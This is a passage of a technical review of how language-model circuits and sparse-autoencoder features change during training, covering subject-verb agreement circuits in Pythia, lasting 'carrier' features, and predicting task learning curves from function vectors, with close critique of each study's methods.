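The early features included detectors for particular words and word endings, such as one for "-ists" that helps with "elitists" but not with "keys". By 4 billion tokens, features for whole classes of noun had become important. The preposition feature, which would respond to "to" in "The keys to the cabinet", had almost all of its effect at the last checkpoint, although accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens. In OLMo, too, new features for classes such as plural countable objects became important between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, after accuracy had mostly stopped rising.

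Bayazit and colleagues also found that, among the 100 Pythia features with the largest effects, most of the top-ranked ones mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, while many of the others mattered at only one of those points.

Only the second of the two intervals shows the mechanism changing while the ability stays stable. The checkpoint at 1 billion tokens is about step 512, when the models Yao and colleagues tested could not yet handle sentences with subjects like "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia-1B had begun to learn some easier cases by then, such as irregular plurals without a second noun. The shift from word endings to noun classes between 1 and 4 billion tokens therefore partly reflects the model learning the task.

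Some of the late features also do not clearly fit a progression from fragments to grammar. Of the nine features listed as specific to Pythia's last checkpoint, two respond to line breaks and one has no readable label. Of the seven on the corresponding OLMo list, three respond to line breaks and two have no label. The test sentences contain no line breaks, so the line-break label describes where a feature is most active, not what it contributes to agreement.

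The crosscoder also captures less of the model later in training. When the researchers replaced Pythia's middle-layer activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens of training, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The crosscoder's features could therefore be missing something important to the final model.

### Partial merging across languages

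In BLOOM, Bayazit and colleagues could also test whether a feature serves one language or several. Some separate features appear to merge. At 550 million tokens, an English-only feature for "that" was among the most important. By 6 billion, BLOOM also had a feature for "that" and "who" that responded to text in English, Arabic, French, Portuguese and Spanish. An English-only feature for "that" still mattered at 55 and 341 billion tokens, so the merging was incomplete.

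The researchers identified the ten features with the largest effects on number agreement in each of six languages, then counted how many each pair of languages shared. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped moderately at 6 billion tokens, slightly less at 55 billion, and much more at 341 billion. Accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints, so accuracy alone would not reveal this change either.

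Hindi and Arabic had less in common with the other languages. Most of Hindi's overlap came from features for punctuation and brackets, while many of its other important features, which marked possession or verb aspect, were active only in Hindi. The researchers suggest that the shared Latin script and similar agreement rules help the four European languages. In Hindi, by contrast, a verb can agree with its object. Hindi also made up only about 2% of the training text and Arabic 5%, compared with 15% for French. Since Hindi and Arabic differ from the European languages in script, grammar and amount of training text, the comparison cannot show which difference matters most.

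Even among the European languages, greater overlap does not necessarily mean more shared grammar. The published lists for English and French share seven features that are specific to the last checkpoint. Two respond to punctuation or brackets, and the other five have no readable label. Some of these may serve a grammatical purpose that the annotators could not recognise.

### Fewer neurons at the subject

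Features in one layer cannot show how the plural number gets from "keys" to "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb. Yao and colleagues traced this path through individual neurons and attention heads. They started with the MLP neurons at the subject. At each checkpoint they ranked these neurons by attribution score, took the k highest-ranked ones, and intervened on them as a group:

k50 = the smallest k for which necessity and swap-in sufficiency are both at least 50%

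They tested only values of k that are powers of two, and estimated where the score crosses 50% between them on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the top 16 neurons score 40% on the weaker of the two measures and the top 32 score 60%, k50 is halfway between 2⁴ and 2⁵ on that scale, at 2^4.5, or about 23 neurons. A lower k50 means fewer neurons control the same share of the behaviour.

The table below gives k50 for Pythia-1B and the scores of its three most important heads. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and its swap-in sufficiency. L13 H7 means head 7 in layer 13, counting from zero, so layer 15 is the last layer.

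| Training step | k50 | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Pythia-1B has about 131,000 neurons, so even 555 is only about 0.4% of them. Eight of the ten Pythia-410M seeds trained without major disruption. In those eight, k50 fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end of training. Most of the drop came in the first eighth of training, and the trend was less regular after that. In two of the eight seeds, k50 roughly doubled between its lowest measured value and the end of training, and in Pythia-1B it rose again after step 18,000.

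Many of the neurons stayed important. All 21 neurons in Pythia-1B's set at step 18,000 had been in the set of 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were in the final set of 31. Most of the Pythia-410M seeds showed a similar pattern. Yao and colleagues compared the neurons that appeared in every set after step 8,000 with each seed's smallest set and found a median overlap of 85%.

The two remaining seeds had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. *PolyPythias* had already identified both runs as outliers. Their k50 rose sharply at the same points in training as the spikes:

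- In seed 3, k50 was 12 at step 50,000. The spike came around step 83,000, and k50 jumped and then fell again to 30 by the end. None of the original 12 neurons were in the final set. Agreement itself was not affected.
- In seed 4, k50 was 35 at step 50,000. After a spike around step 123,000, the model lost much of its ability to handle agreement and had to relearn it. At the end k50 was still 255, and only one of the original 35 neurons was in the final set.

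Seed 3 is the clearest case of a stable ability with a changed mechanism, because the model kept choosing the right verb while its most important subject neurons changed completely. Anyone tracking only agreement accuracy would have missed the change. Yao and colleagues suggest that seed 4 may have had too little training left for the set of neurons to shrink again. With one run of each kind, it is hard to say how often either outcome follows a loss spike.

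### A different head takes over

At step 2,000, two heads in the last layer carried most of the information about the subject's number in Pythia-1B. By step 18,000, L13 H7 had become the most important head. At the end of training, its score was 67.1%, while the score of L15 H7, which was originally the most important, had fallen to 3.9%.

The neurons changed route along with the heads. To find a neuron's route, Yao and colleagues swapped in its activity from the other sentence of the pair, then repeated the swap while preventing one head from passing on the change:

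effect through the head = sufficiency of the neuron − sufficiency of the neuron with the head blocked

They did this for the top 32 neurons at the subject and at the preposition, and used a similar test for the top 32 at the position before the verb. Early in training, most of the neurons on either route worked with L15 H7. Later, many worked with both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end most worked with L13 H7. A neuron can therefore keep registering the plural in "keys" while a different head carries the information onward.

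The new route also works somewhat differently. Layer 15 is the last layer, so no later layers process the output of its heads. The output of L13 H7 passes through two more layers, where neurons help turn it into a preference for "are". The heads in layer 15 read the subject's number almost entirely at "keys". By the end of training, L13 H7 also read it at "to", where the effect was about half as large as at "keys". The model must therefore have copied some of the information to the preposition before this head read it.

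The leading head also changed in six of the ten Pythia-410M seeds. Two of those six had loss spikes, which may have caused the change. The other four were among the eight seeds without loss spikes. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of these four and in a later layer in one.

None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. A change in the third head alone is enough to produce this result, though, and that head may do very little. In Pythia-1B, the third-ranked head scored 7.2% at step 2,000, and a different head ranked third at step 143,000 with 6.4%.

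### The final circuit in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit from the finished Pythia-1B model, with 18 neurons and one head. In "The keys to the cabinet", it works as follows:

1. At "keys", ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to the plural. They are nearly silent on singular nouns and on words that are not nouns, so the singular is in effect the default.
2. L13 H7 carries the number to "cabinet".
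3. At "cabinet", eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Three push towards the correct form and five push against it.

The five neurons that push against the correct verb are part of the computation. Replacing all of them with their average activity raised the agreement gap by 24.7%. Yao and colleagues kept them in the circuit because they wanted it to reflect what the model does, including the parts that work against the correct verb.

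The circuit's necessity and sufficiency are calculated from four agreement gaps, averaged over the test pairs. When the base sentence is "The keys to the cabinet", a positive gap means the model prefers "are".

| Intervention | Average agreement gap |
|---|---|
| None, base sentence ("keys") | +3.48 |
| None, other sentence of the pair ("key") | −3.48 |
| Replace the circuit's activity with its average | +0.76 |
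| Swap in the circuit's activity from the other sentence | −2.29 |

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

swap-in sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

At a gap of 3.48, "are" is about 32 times as probable as "is". Averaging out the circuit reduces that ratio to about two. Swapping in the activity from "The key to the cabinet" makes "is" about ten times as probable as "are", even though the input still contains "keys".

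For comparison, Yao and colleagues intervened on L13 H7 together with every neuron in the same layers and positions, roughly 115,000 in all. Necessity was 83% and sufficiency was 88%, each only five points higher. They also left the circuit alone and replaced the activity of all the other neurons in those layers and positions with activity from sentences whose subject had the opposite number. The gap hardly changed, from 3.48 to 3.54. These results are strong evidence that the 18 neurons carry most of the number information on this route.

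Most of the circuit's effect comes from the head, though. On its own, L13 H7 has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, and adding the neurons raises these scores by 11 and 15 points. One direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounts for essentially the whole effect.

The selection was partly manual. Yao and colleagues chose the head from their earlier results, took neurons with high attribution scores, and added a few they had picked by hand using another method. They then removed three of the 21 candidates because the circuit worked nearly as well without them. They do not claim the result is the smallest or best possible circuit. Another researcher could reasonably choose a different set, and the procedure would be hard to repeat automatically at every checkpoint.

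The circuit is also incomplete. It leaves out L15 H2, which still had a score of 14.2%, the neurons at the preposition, and the first layer's MLP, which may be the first component to detect that "keys" is plural. Averaging the MLP's output at the subject damaged the predictions so broadly that the test could not isolate the MLP's role in agreement.

Within these limits, the circuit also works well on sentences that weren't used to find it. Its sufficiency was 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, 82% with new subjects and 85% with new verbs. The main failure was when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet often", where sufficiency fell to 42%. This may be because the eight neurons near the output work best directly after a noun.

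### The same algorithm with different components

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) had earlier examined agreement and three other tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the researchers used attribution scores to find a small circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. To measure this, they replaced the activity in all other connections with activity from a contrasting sentence. This is a keep-only test, unlike the swap-in test of Yao and colleagues.

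The best-known conclusion of Tigges and colleagues is that the algorithm stays the same while the components change. Their evidence for the algorithm comes from indirect object identification, not agreement. In that task, some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on which name it was, and a last group copies the remaining name or lowers the probability of the repeated one. At each checkpoint the researchers classified heads by these functions and calculated

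share of a step explained = effect of the heads with the expected function / effect of all heads that could contribute to that step

Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed roughly level in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. Individual heads were much less stable. One head in Pythia-160M started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, so the model's performance held steady.

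Tigges and colleagues report learning curves, circuit sizes and the overlap between circuits for subject-verb agreement. Models of different sizes learned the task after similar amounts of text, and all but the smallest reached about the same final performance. The circuit changed somewhat from one checkpoint to the next, but over time it became more like the final circuit.

Tigges and colleagues found no consistent shrinkage, but this need not conflict with the falling k50, because the two studies count different things. Tigges and colleagues count each layer's MLP as a single component, whether five of its neurons matter or 500. A circuit can lose most of its neurons without getting smaller by their measure.

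The algorithm for agreement is stable in broad outline but not in detail. At both step 2,000 and step 143,000, neurons at "keys" register the plural, a late head moves it to "cabinet", and the model raises the probability of "are". But the final Pythia-1B model also reads the grammatical number at "to" and processes it in two more layers, which its early circuit did not do. Nobody has applied the step-by-step test of Tigges and colleagues to agreement.

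A smaller experiment in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that the noun between subject and verb, "cabinet" in the running example, had a small and steady influence on agreement throughout training. Replacing the residual stream at that noun with its value from a matched control sentence had an effect on agreement of +0.020 at step 256 and +0.022 at the end of training. The test changes everything at that position at once, so it would not detect one head replacing another.

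The mechanisms behind other abilities also seem to change during training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a circuit that shrank from 24 components at step 1,000 to 13 at step 143,000. Over that period, three different heads were the most important in one layer at different times. Two heads helped performance earlier in training, but by step 32,000, removing either one improved it.

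Changes can also come very late in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports the necessity of a circuit for indirect object identification in OLMo-2-1B. It was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, but only 9% to 13% after the short final stage, in which the developers changed the mix of training text. Even after trillions of tokens, a circuit can evidently lose most of its importance when the training data change.

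### What the early circuit reveals about the later one

In these experiments, the models could already do subject-verb agreement when researchers first measured a reliable circuit for it, so the early circuit could not have predicted the ability. It could still have helped predict the later mechanism, and the results allow a rough estimate of how well.

Predicting that the leading attention head would stay the same would often have been wrong. The prediction would have been right in four of the eight ordinary Pythia-410M seeds. In Pythia-1B, L13 H7 was not among the five most important heads at step 2,000, so that ranking gave no indication of its later role.

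Neurons would have been easier to predict, but only from somewhat later in training. In Pythia-1B, the set shrank from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 83 at step 5,000. Of those 83, 70 had been in the earlier set, so only about one in eight of the earlier neurons remained. The set at step 8,000 would have been a much better guide. Half of its 42 neurons were still in the set at step 18,000, and they made up the whole set by then.

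Predicting only the leading head's approximate depth would have been more accurate still. In all ten Pythia-410M seeds, the leading head was in the last third of the layers at both step 2,000 and step 143,000, even when it was not the same head. The same was true of Pythia-1B. Someone monitoring a model through a component found early in training could mistake a decline in that component's score, such as that of L15 H7, for the loss of an ability the model still has.

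Yao and colleagues suggest that the large early circuit serves as a scaffold on which the smaller one forms. The neurons that carry over are consistent with this idea, but they might also carry over because they were the best plural detectors available, even if the rest of the early circuit had no effect on the later one. Distinguishing these explanations would require an intervention during training.

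## Early features that last to the end of training

Early structure might also serve as a scaffold for a whole model, not only for one circuit such as subject-verb agreement. This idea came from image classifiers. Across the 55 training runs in *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks*, general features formed first, then features for groups of classes, and then features for single classes. In a May 2026 study, researchers looked for a scaffold in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They found about 50 features in each model that mostly formed early and then lasted, and they tried to predict at step 1,000 which features these would be.

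### Following features by when they fire

The researchers trained a separate Top-k SAE for each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. Each dictionary was 64 times as wide as the residual stream, or 49,152 entries for Pythia-160M. In each layer, fewer than 1,100 of these entries were active on at least 0.5% of the test samples.

Because separate SAEs do not share feature numbers, the researchers matched features by their firing patterns. They ran neighbouring checkpoints on the same text and calculated

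r = correlation between feature i's activity at one checkpoint and feature j's activity at the next, over the same tokens

They treated the two as the same feature if r was at least 0.5. This test works even when a feature's output direction has rotated. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used firing correlations to compare individual neurons. It found that 1–5% of neurons consistently fire on the same inputs across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds.

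A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, because one feature's activity then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other's. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a similarity cut-off of 0.7 to match features between dictionaries. Lenient matches are a particular problem in a chain. If feature A matches B at 0.5 and B matches C at 0.5, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. A feature followed from step 1,000 to step 143,000 could therefore end up firing on quite different text, even if every match along the way met the standard.

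### Which features count as carriers

The researchers call a feature a persistent carrier if its chain of matches covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. By step 1,000, 73% of the carriers in Pythia-160M and 59% of those in Pythia-410M already existed.

The definition guarantees part of this result. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 has only three checkpoints left, so it can never qualify. The researchers also tried stricter definitions for Pythia-160M:

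| Checkpoints required | Carriers | Carriers present by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 6 | 51 | 37 (73%) |
| At least 5 of 6 | 43 | 37 (86%) |
| All 6 | 37 | 37 (100%) |

They interpret the rising percentage as stronger evidence that the scaffold forms early. But the number of early carriers is 37 in every row, so the percentage rises only because the stricter definitions remove carriers that formed later. The last row has to be 100%, because any feature present at all six checkpoints is present at step 1,000.

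Carriers also tend to be broad. The researchers built a hierarchy in which one feature sits above another if it fires more often and is active on a large enough share of the tokens that activate the other. A feature with at least ten others below it is a root, and being a root is one of their criteria for a carrier. One carrier in Pythia-160M, which responds to sentence openings such as "Although", "Despite" and "However", had 243 features below it.

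The researchers report that about a third of the carriers present at step 1,000 were already weakly active in the untrained model. But matches with step 0 are especially doubtful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with different seeds on a GPT-2 model with random parameters, and few features reappeared reliably across SAEs. Many of those features still received plausible automatic labels, so a readable label at step 0 does little to reduce the doubt.

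### Removing the carriers together

The researchers first ablated features one at a time and found that broad and narrow features had statistically indistinguishable effects on the loss per firing. They then removed all the carriers in all four layers at once. This can reveal an effect that single ablations miss, because later layers often hold the same information as earlier ones and can compensate for its removal.

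They compared the carriers with two other groups containing the same number of features. The table shows how much each ablation raised the loss, in nats.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | +0.90 | +0.52 |
| Comparison features | +0.57 | +0.14 |
| Control features | −0.01 | +0.24 |

The probability of the correct token typically falls to about 40% of its previous value when the loss rises by 0.90 nats, and to about 60% when the loss rises by 0.52 nats.

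The carriers had the largest average effect in both models, but the evidence is weaker than the researchers' description of them as "far more load-bearing" than other features. In Pythia-160M, the groups' confidence intervals overlap. In Pythia-410M, the control features had nearly half the effect of the carriers and a larger effect than the other comparison group, though they should have had almost none, as in the smaller model. The researchers also report a 91-fold gap in Pythia-160M, which apparently comes from dividing 0.90 by a control effect of about 0.01. That ratio is not very informative because the control effect is indistinguishable from zero. The absolute difference between carriers and controls is more useful, and in Pythia-410M it is 0.28 nats.

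Groups matched by number of features may also differ in how often those features fire. If each firing matters about equally, as the single-feature results suggest, removing a group that fires more often will hurt performance more. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this in their ablations by removing four rarely recurring features for every commonly recurring one. The carrier study would be more convincing with a similar adjustment.

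Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared neurons directly, without SAEs, in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. They matched neurons across five GPT-2 models at 25%, 50% and 75% of training by how strongly their activations correlated, after subtracting the correlation expected from a randomly rotated layer. About 5% of neurons had close counterparts in another model, and more than 80% of these still did at the next checkpoint. Zeroing the shared neurons changed the models' predictions far more than zeroing the others, especially in the first layer.

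This supports the idea that recurring units can be important. However, the first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training, so the experiment cannot show whether these neurons formed early. As a control, the paper describes removing all the other neurons, roughly 95% of the total, with minimal effect. That is hard to believe for a working language model, and the control group may have been smaller than described.

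### The unreadable features that account for the damage

The researchers had a language model label each of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M based on the eight tokens that activated it most. It labeled 32 of them with high or medium confidence, using labels such as discourse markers, word endings and legal boilerplate. The other 19 were hard to interpret. Many of these responded to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, or to the replacement symbol that software displays when it cannot decode text.

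The researchers then removed the two sets separately:

| Carriers removed | Increase in loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 hard to interpret | +0.91 nats | +0.06 to +2.55 |
| 32 readable | +0.001 nats | −0.31 to +0.17 |

In this analysis, removing all 51 carriers increased the loss by 1.00 nats, so the 19 unreadable features account for nearly all of that increase. The estimate for these 19 is very imprecise, though, and its interval barely excludes zero.

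This raises the objection that the scaffold mostly reflects how the tokenizer splits unusual characters. The researchers reply that the scaffold remains even without those 19 features, because the readable carriers also form early, persist and sit above many other features. Their reply supports the claim that the hierarchy exists, but not the claim that the model depends on it. When the 19 features are excluded, removing the scaffold does almost no measured harm.

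"Hard to interpret" may also be too harsh for some of the 19. The researchers gave a second language model the top tokens of 20 carriers without the original labels. Its labels matched the original concepts for 18 of them, sometimes with higher confidence. For one layer 2 feature whose top tokens were all replacement symbols, its label was a detector of encoding errors. Such a feature could have a clear function, but it would be an odd basis for a general account of how a model organises language.

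### Predicting which features will last

At step 1,000, Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features across the four layers, and 37 of them became carriers. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to measurements of the features' activity at that checkpoint. The most useful measurement was the entropy of a feature's firing pattern, which is higher when the feature responds to a wider variety of text. The second most useful was the number of features below the feature in the hierarchy.

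The forecast had an AUC of 0.80 in Pythia-160M and 0.83 in Pythia-410M. AUC is the probability that the forecast gives a randomly chosen future carrier a higher score than a randomly chosen feature that will not become one. A random forecast would have an AUC of 0.50, so the measurements contain some information about which features will become carriers.

An AUC of 0.80 does not mean that the forecast identifies 80% of the carriers. Only 1.2% of the features at step 1,000 became carriers, and even a small proportion of errors among the other 3,161 produces many false alarms. On average, about 20% of those features, or roughly 630, scored higher than a given carrier. The researchers report how many carriers would appear in shortlists of different lengths:

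| Top-ranked features on the shortlist | Future carriers among them | Share of the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4 | 10.8% |
| 74 | 5 | 6.8% |
| 185 | 11 | 5.9% |
| 370 | 17 | 4.6% |

The forecast's shortlist of 37 features, equal to the actual number of carriers, included four carriers and missed 33. Of those 33, 14 formed after step 1,000, so no shortlist could have included them. The result is still about nine times better than choosing at random. The forecast could help someone decide which features to inspect first, but most of the effort would go into features that do not last.

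The test was also easier than a real forecast. In five-fold cross-validation, the regression learns from four-fifths of the features and predicts outcomes for the remaining fifth. To learn, it needs outcomes from the end of the same training run, which nobody would have at step 1,000. A forecaster would need to fit the regression to an earlier model and hope that it also worked on the new one.

One of the reported checks cannot be right as described. The researchers left out one layer at a time and report an AUC of 0.76 for layer 11 of Pythia-160M. But that layer had no carriers, which are what the forecast is meant to find, and an AUC cannot be calculated without at least one.

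Of the features that formed in Pythia-160M by step 1,000, 43% of those with the broadest firing patterns lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. Part of this gap may exist because SAEs find broad features again more easily, rather than because the model keeps more of them. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained several SAEs with different seeds on one layer of the finished Pythia-160M and matched the features by output direction. The average similarity was 0.514 for the rarest features and 0.964 for the most frequent, although the model was the same. Some narrow features could therefore seem to disappear between checkpoints only because the next SAE did not learn them.

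Even a perfect forecast of which features will last would not predict which tasks the model will master. The researchers measured the carriers' importance by the loss on ordinary text and did not link them to the emergence of any ability. A feature for sentence openings could last throughout training whether or not the model learns arithmetic or subject-verb agreement.

### Putting the early output directions back

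The carriers' firing patterns changed little after step 1,000, while their output directions kept changing until the end of training. The researchers conclude that a feature's function settles before its direction does. SAE-Track and the Pythia crosscoder independently showed that directions kept rotating long after features had formed.

However, the matching method exaggerates how much more stable a feature's firing is than its direction. The method keeps a feature only if its firing pattern at one checkpoint correlates with its pattern at the next. This excludes features whose firing changes too much, but it doesn't exclude features for changing direction.

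In a transplant test, the researchers checked whether the carriers' early output directions would work in the trained model. A carrier with activity z on a token normally adds z · d(final) to the residual stream, where d(final) is its output direction at the end of training. The transplant keeps the activity but adds z · d(early) instead, where d(early) is the carrier's output direction early in training. This swap hurt the model's performance about as much as ablating the carriers.

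The similarity to ablation would be explained if the directions have rotated far enough. Suppose a carrier has activity 4 and its early and final directions, both of length one, have a dot product of 0.1. The transplant then supplies only 0.4 along the direction that later layers have learned to use, which is 90% less than expected, and the rest of the vector may interfere with other features.

The early feature is therefore not sufficient without later adjustments to its output and to the components that use that output. The early direction may still have helped later layers form before they adapted to a different direction.

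### What separate dictionaries can produce by themselves

The SAEs had very little training. For layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the researchers report a standard amount of 128,000 tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much data SAEs need by comparing them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Pythia-160M, only 1.72% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 14.86% did after 50 million.

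Ghosh and colleagues required both the input and output directions to be similar, which is a much stricter test than a firing correlation of 0.5, so the low percentages do not mean that nearly all the carrier matches are wrong. The carrier researchers also repeated part of their analysis with more SAE training and with different seeds. The number of carriers changed by at most 12%, although the repeats may not have found the same carriers. The gap between carriers and non-carriers in Pythia-410M appeared in every repeat.

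Reconstruction was also poor in the layers for which the researchers report it. The usual measure is

loss recovered = (loss with the layer ablated − loss with the SAE's reconstruction) / (loss with the layer ablated − loss of the untouched model)

A perfect SAE scores 1. In Pythia-410M, the SAE for layer 11 scored 0.58 and the one for the last layer scored 0.33. The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma and Qwen models typically scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Ghosh and colleagues used zero ablation as the baseline, while the carrier study used mean ablation, which usually does less damage and so makes a high score harder to reach. Even so, SAEs that score 0.33 and 0.58 leave out much of what later layers use, so ablating their features may give an incomplete picture of the model.

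A comparison within a single checkpoint would help show whether the carriers' history matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features in one case, so some features are much easier to recover than others. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of a fully trained GPT-2 and grouped the features by how often they reappeared. Features found in nearly every SAE carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Features that recur across SAEs can therefore matter more even when the model has not changed.

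The carriers' importance could have the same explanation. To test this, researchers could train several SAEs on the final Pythia checkpoint, select the features that recur most reliably across them, and remove as many of these as there are carriers. If this harmed the model about as much as removing the carriers does, knowing the features' history from step 1,000 onwards would add little to what researchers can learn from the finished model.

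Separate dictionaries also complicate the claim that features form, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training. The gaps between checkpoints range from 1,000 to 40,000 steps. If differences between SAEs caused 300 false births in every comparison, regardless of the gap, the apparent birth rate would be 0.3 per step over the first gap and 0.0075 per step over a gap of 40,000 steps. This is a 40-fold difference without any change in the true rate.

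A similar problem occurs in evolutionary biology, where dividing a noisy amount of change by the time elapsed makes evolution look faster over short periods (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024, *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*). Early training in Pythia-160M was probably still unusually active, since the raw count of births was about five times as high in the first phase as in all later training. That difference is much smaller than the 40-fold figure suggests. The raw count weights each feature by the number of tokens on which it fires.

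### A late collapse in one layer

The number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, and no carriers remained. The model's overall validation loss kept falling throughout, so the loss curve did not show the change.

Measurements that do not use an SAE confirm that the model itself changed. The average length of the residual stream vector in that layer rose from 62 to 99, while it fell in the other three layers examined. The largest single activation dropped from 108 to 15. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions the activity is spread over, fell from 84 to 28 and reached 13 by the end of training.

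The SAE also stopped working properly. Its loss-recovery score was −0.33 at the end, meaning its reconstruction hurt predictions more than replacing the layer's activity with its average did. Training the SAE on ten times as many tokens raised the score only to 0.01 and the number of active features only from 37 to 38. The last layer of Pythia-410M did not collapse similarly, so this may be specific to the smaller model.

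The collapse affects the claim that carriers organise the features that form after them. In Pythia-160M, the share of active features that were carriers or sat below one in the hierarchy rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. The researchers describe this as the carriers recruiting other features. But about half of the rise came between steps 80,000 and 120,000, mainly because the total number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295. The number in the carriers' hierarchy grew only from 1,396 to 1,415 in that period.

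The hierarchy is also only loosely related to meaning. For example, one feature below the carrier for sentence openings has top tokens that include "crime", "brew", "played" and "crowned". The researchers acknowledge that most of the links reflect contexts in which features fire together, rather than specialised versions of one concept. Firing together does not show whether the narrower features needed the broad one to form.

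## Predicting learning curves from the similarity of internal representations

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* connects internal representations to task performance more directly than the study of lasting features did. The paper predicts how accuracy on one task rises during training by combining the learning curves of tasks that the model represents similarly. Many of the predicted curves have the right shape, but the method fills in a missing curve after the fact rather than forecasting one.

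### A shared order of learning

The researchers tested 91 tasks on models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families: Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360. The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, turning "run" into "running" and translating "hola" to "hello". The 38 composite tasks chain simple ones together. For example, one turns "run" into "RUNNING", and another translates "hola" and reverses the result to get "olleh".

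A task's emergence time was the first checkpoint with accuracy above 80%. Tasks emerged in a similar order across models. The rank correlation between two models' emergence times averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations and finding facts in a passage, with multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning near the end.

The paper describes nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but it reports 45. The table of correlations includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, which accounts for the difference. An appendix leaves that model out and reports 36 pairs.

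The agreement depends on using the same fixed threshold for every task. When the researchers instead used the point at which a model first reached 50% or 80% of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.53 and 0.50, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They suggest that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose best accuracy is 10% passes the 80% threshold at 8% accuracy.

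Tasks that never reach the fixed threshold all tie for last place, so two models' task orders can match partly because both models fail at the same tasks. The correlation of 0.81 therefore reflects similarity in task difficulty as well as in the timing of learning.

Composite tasks emerged no earlier than either of their parts in 54 of 76 comparisons. If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last a third of the time. The composite emerged before one of its parts in 19 comparisons and before both in three. All three involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use a single word, so the simple version may not have been easier.

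The study used about 20 checkpoints per model, from at most the first trillion tokens of training. The paper reports a gap of roughly 20 billion tokens between checkpoints, although 20 evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Either gap is too wide to separate early events such as the formation of induction heads, so the shared order mostly concerns abilities that models learn later.

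### Function vectors as descriptions of tasks

To compare tasks inside a model, the researchers represented each task as one vector. They started from function vectors, the task summaries that some attention heads carry. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity at the last token before the answer, across prompts that the model answered correctly. This position is sensible because *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to be effective only when taken from the token immediately before an answer.

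The paper compares two sources for the vector, the summed output of selected heads and the whole residual stream after one layer. The residual stream scored better in eight of the nine models, and the heads scored better in OLMo-2-13B. Most of the paper's function vectors are therefore averages of everything in the residual stream at that position, which can include the prompt's format and vocabulary as well as the task. Two tasks could have similar vectors because their prompts look alike.

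### From similar vectors to a predicted curve

The prediction uses kernel ridge regression, a standard method that estimates an unknown value from the values of similar cases. For each composite task c, the steps are:

1. Scale all task vectors to length one and compute the similarity of every pair, K(i, j) = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2s²). Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and the constant s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
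2. Set task c aside. Put the similarities among the other tasks in a matrix K, and their similarities to c in a list k.
3. Compute one weight for each of the other tasks, w = (K + λI)⁻¹ · k. The inverse prevents two nearly identical tasks from counting twice, and the small constant λ keeps the weights from becoming extreme.
4. Predict the accuracy on c at training step t as Σᵢ wᵢ · aᵢ(t), where aᵢ(t) is the measured accuracy on task i at the same step.

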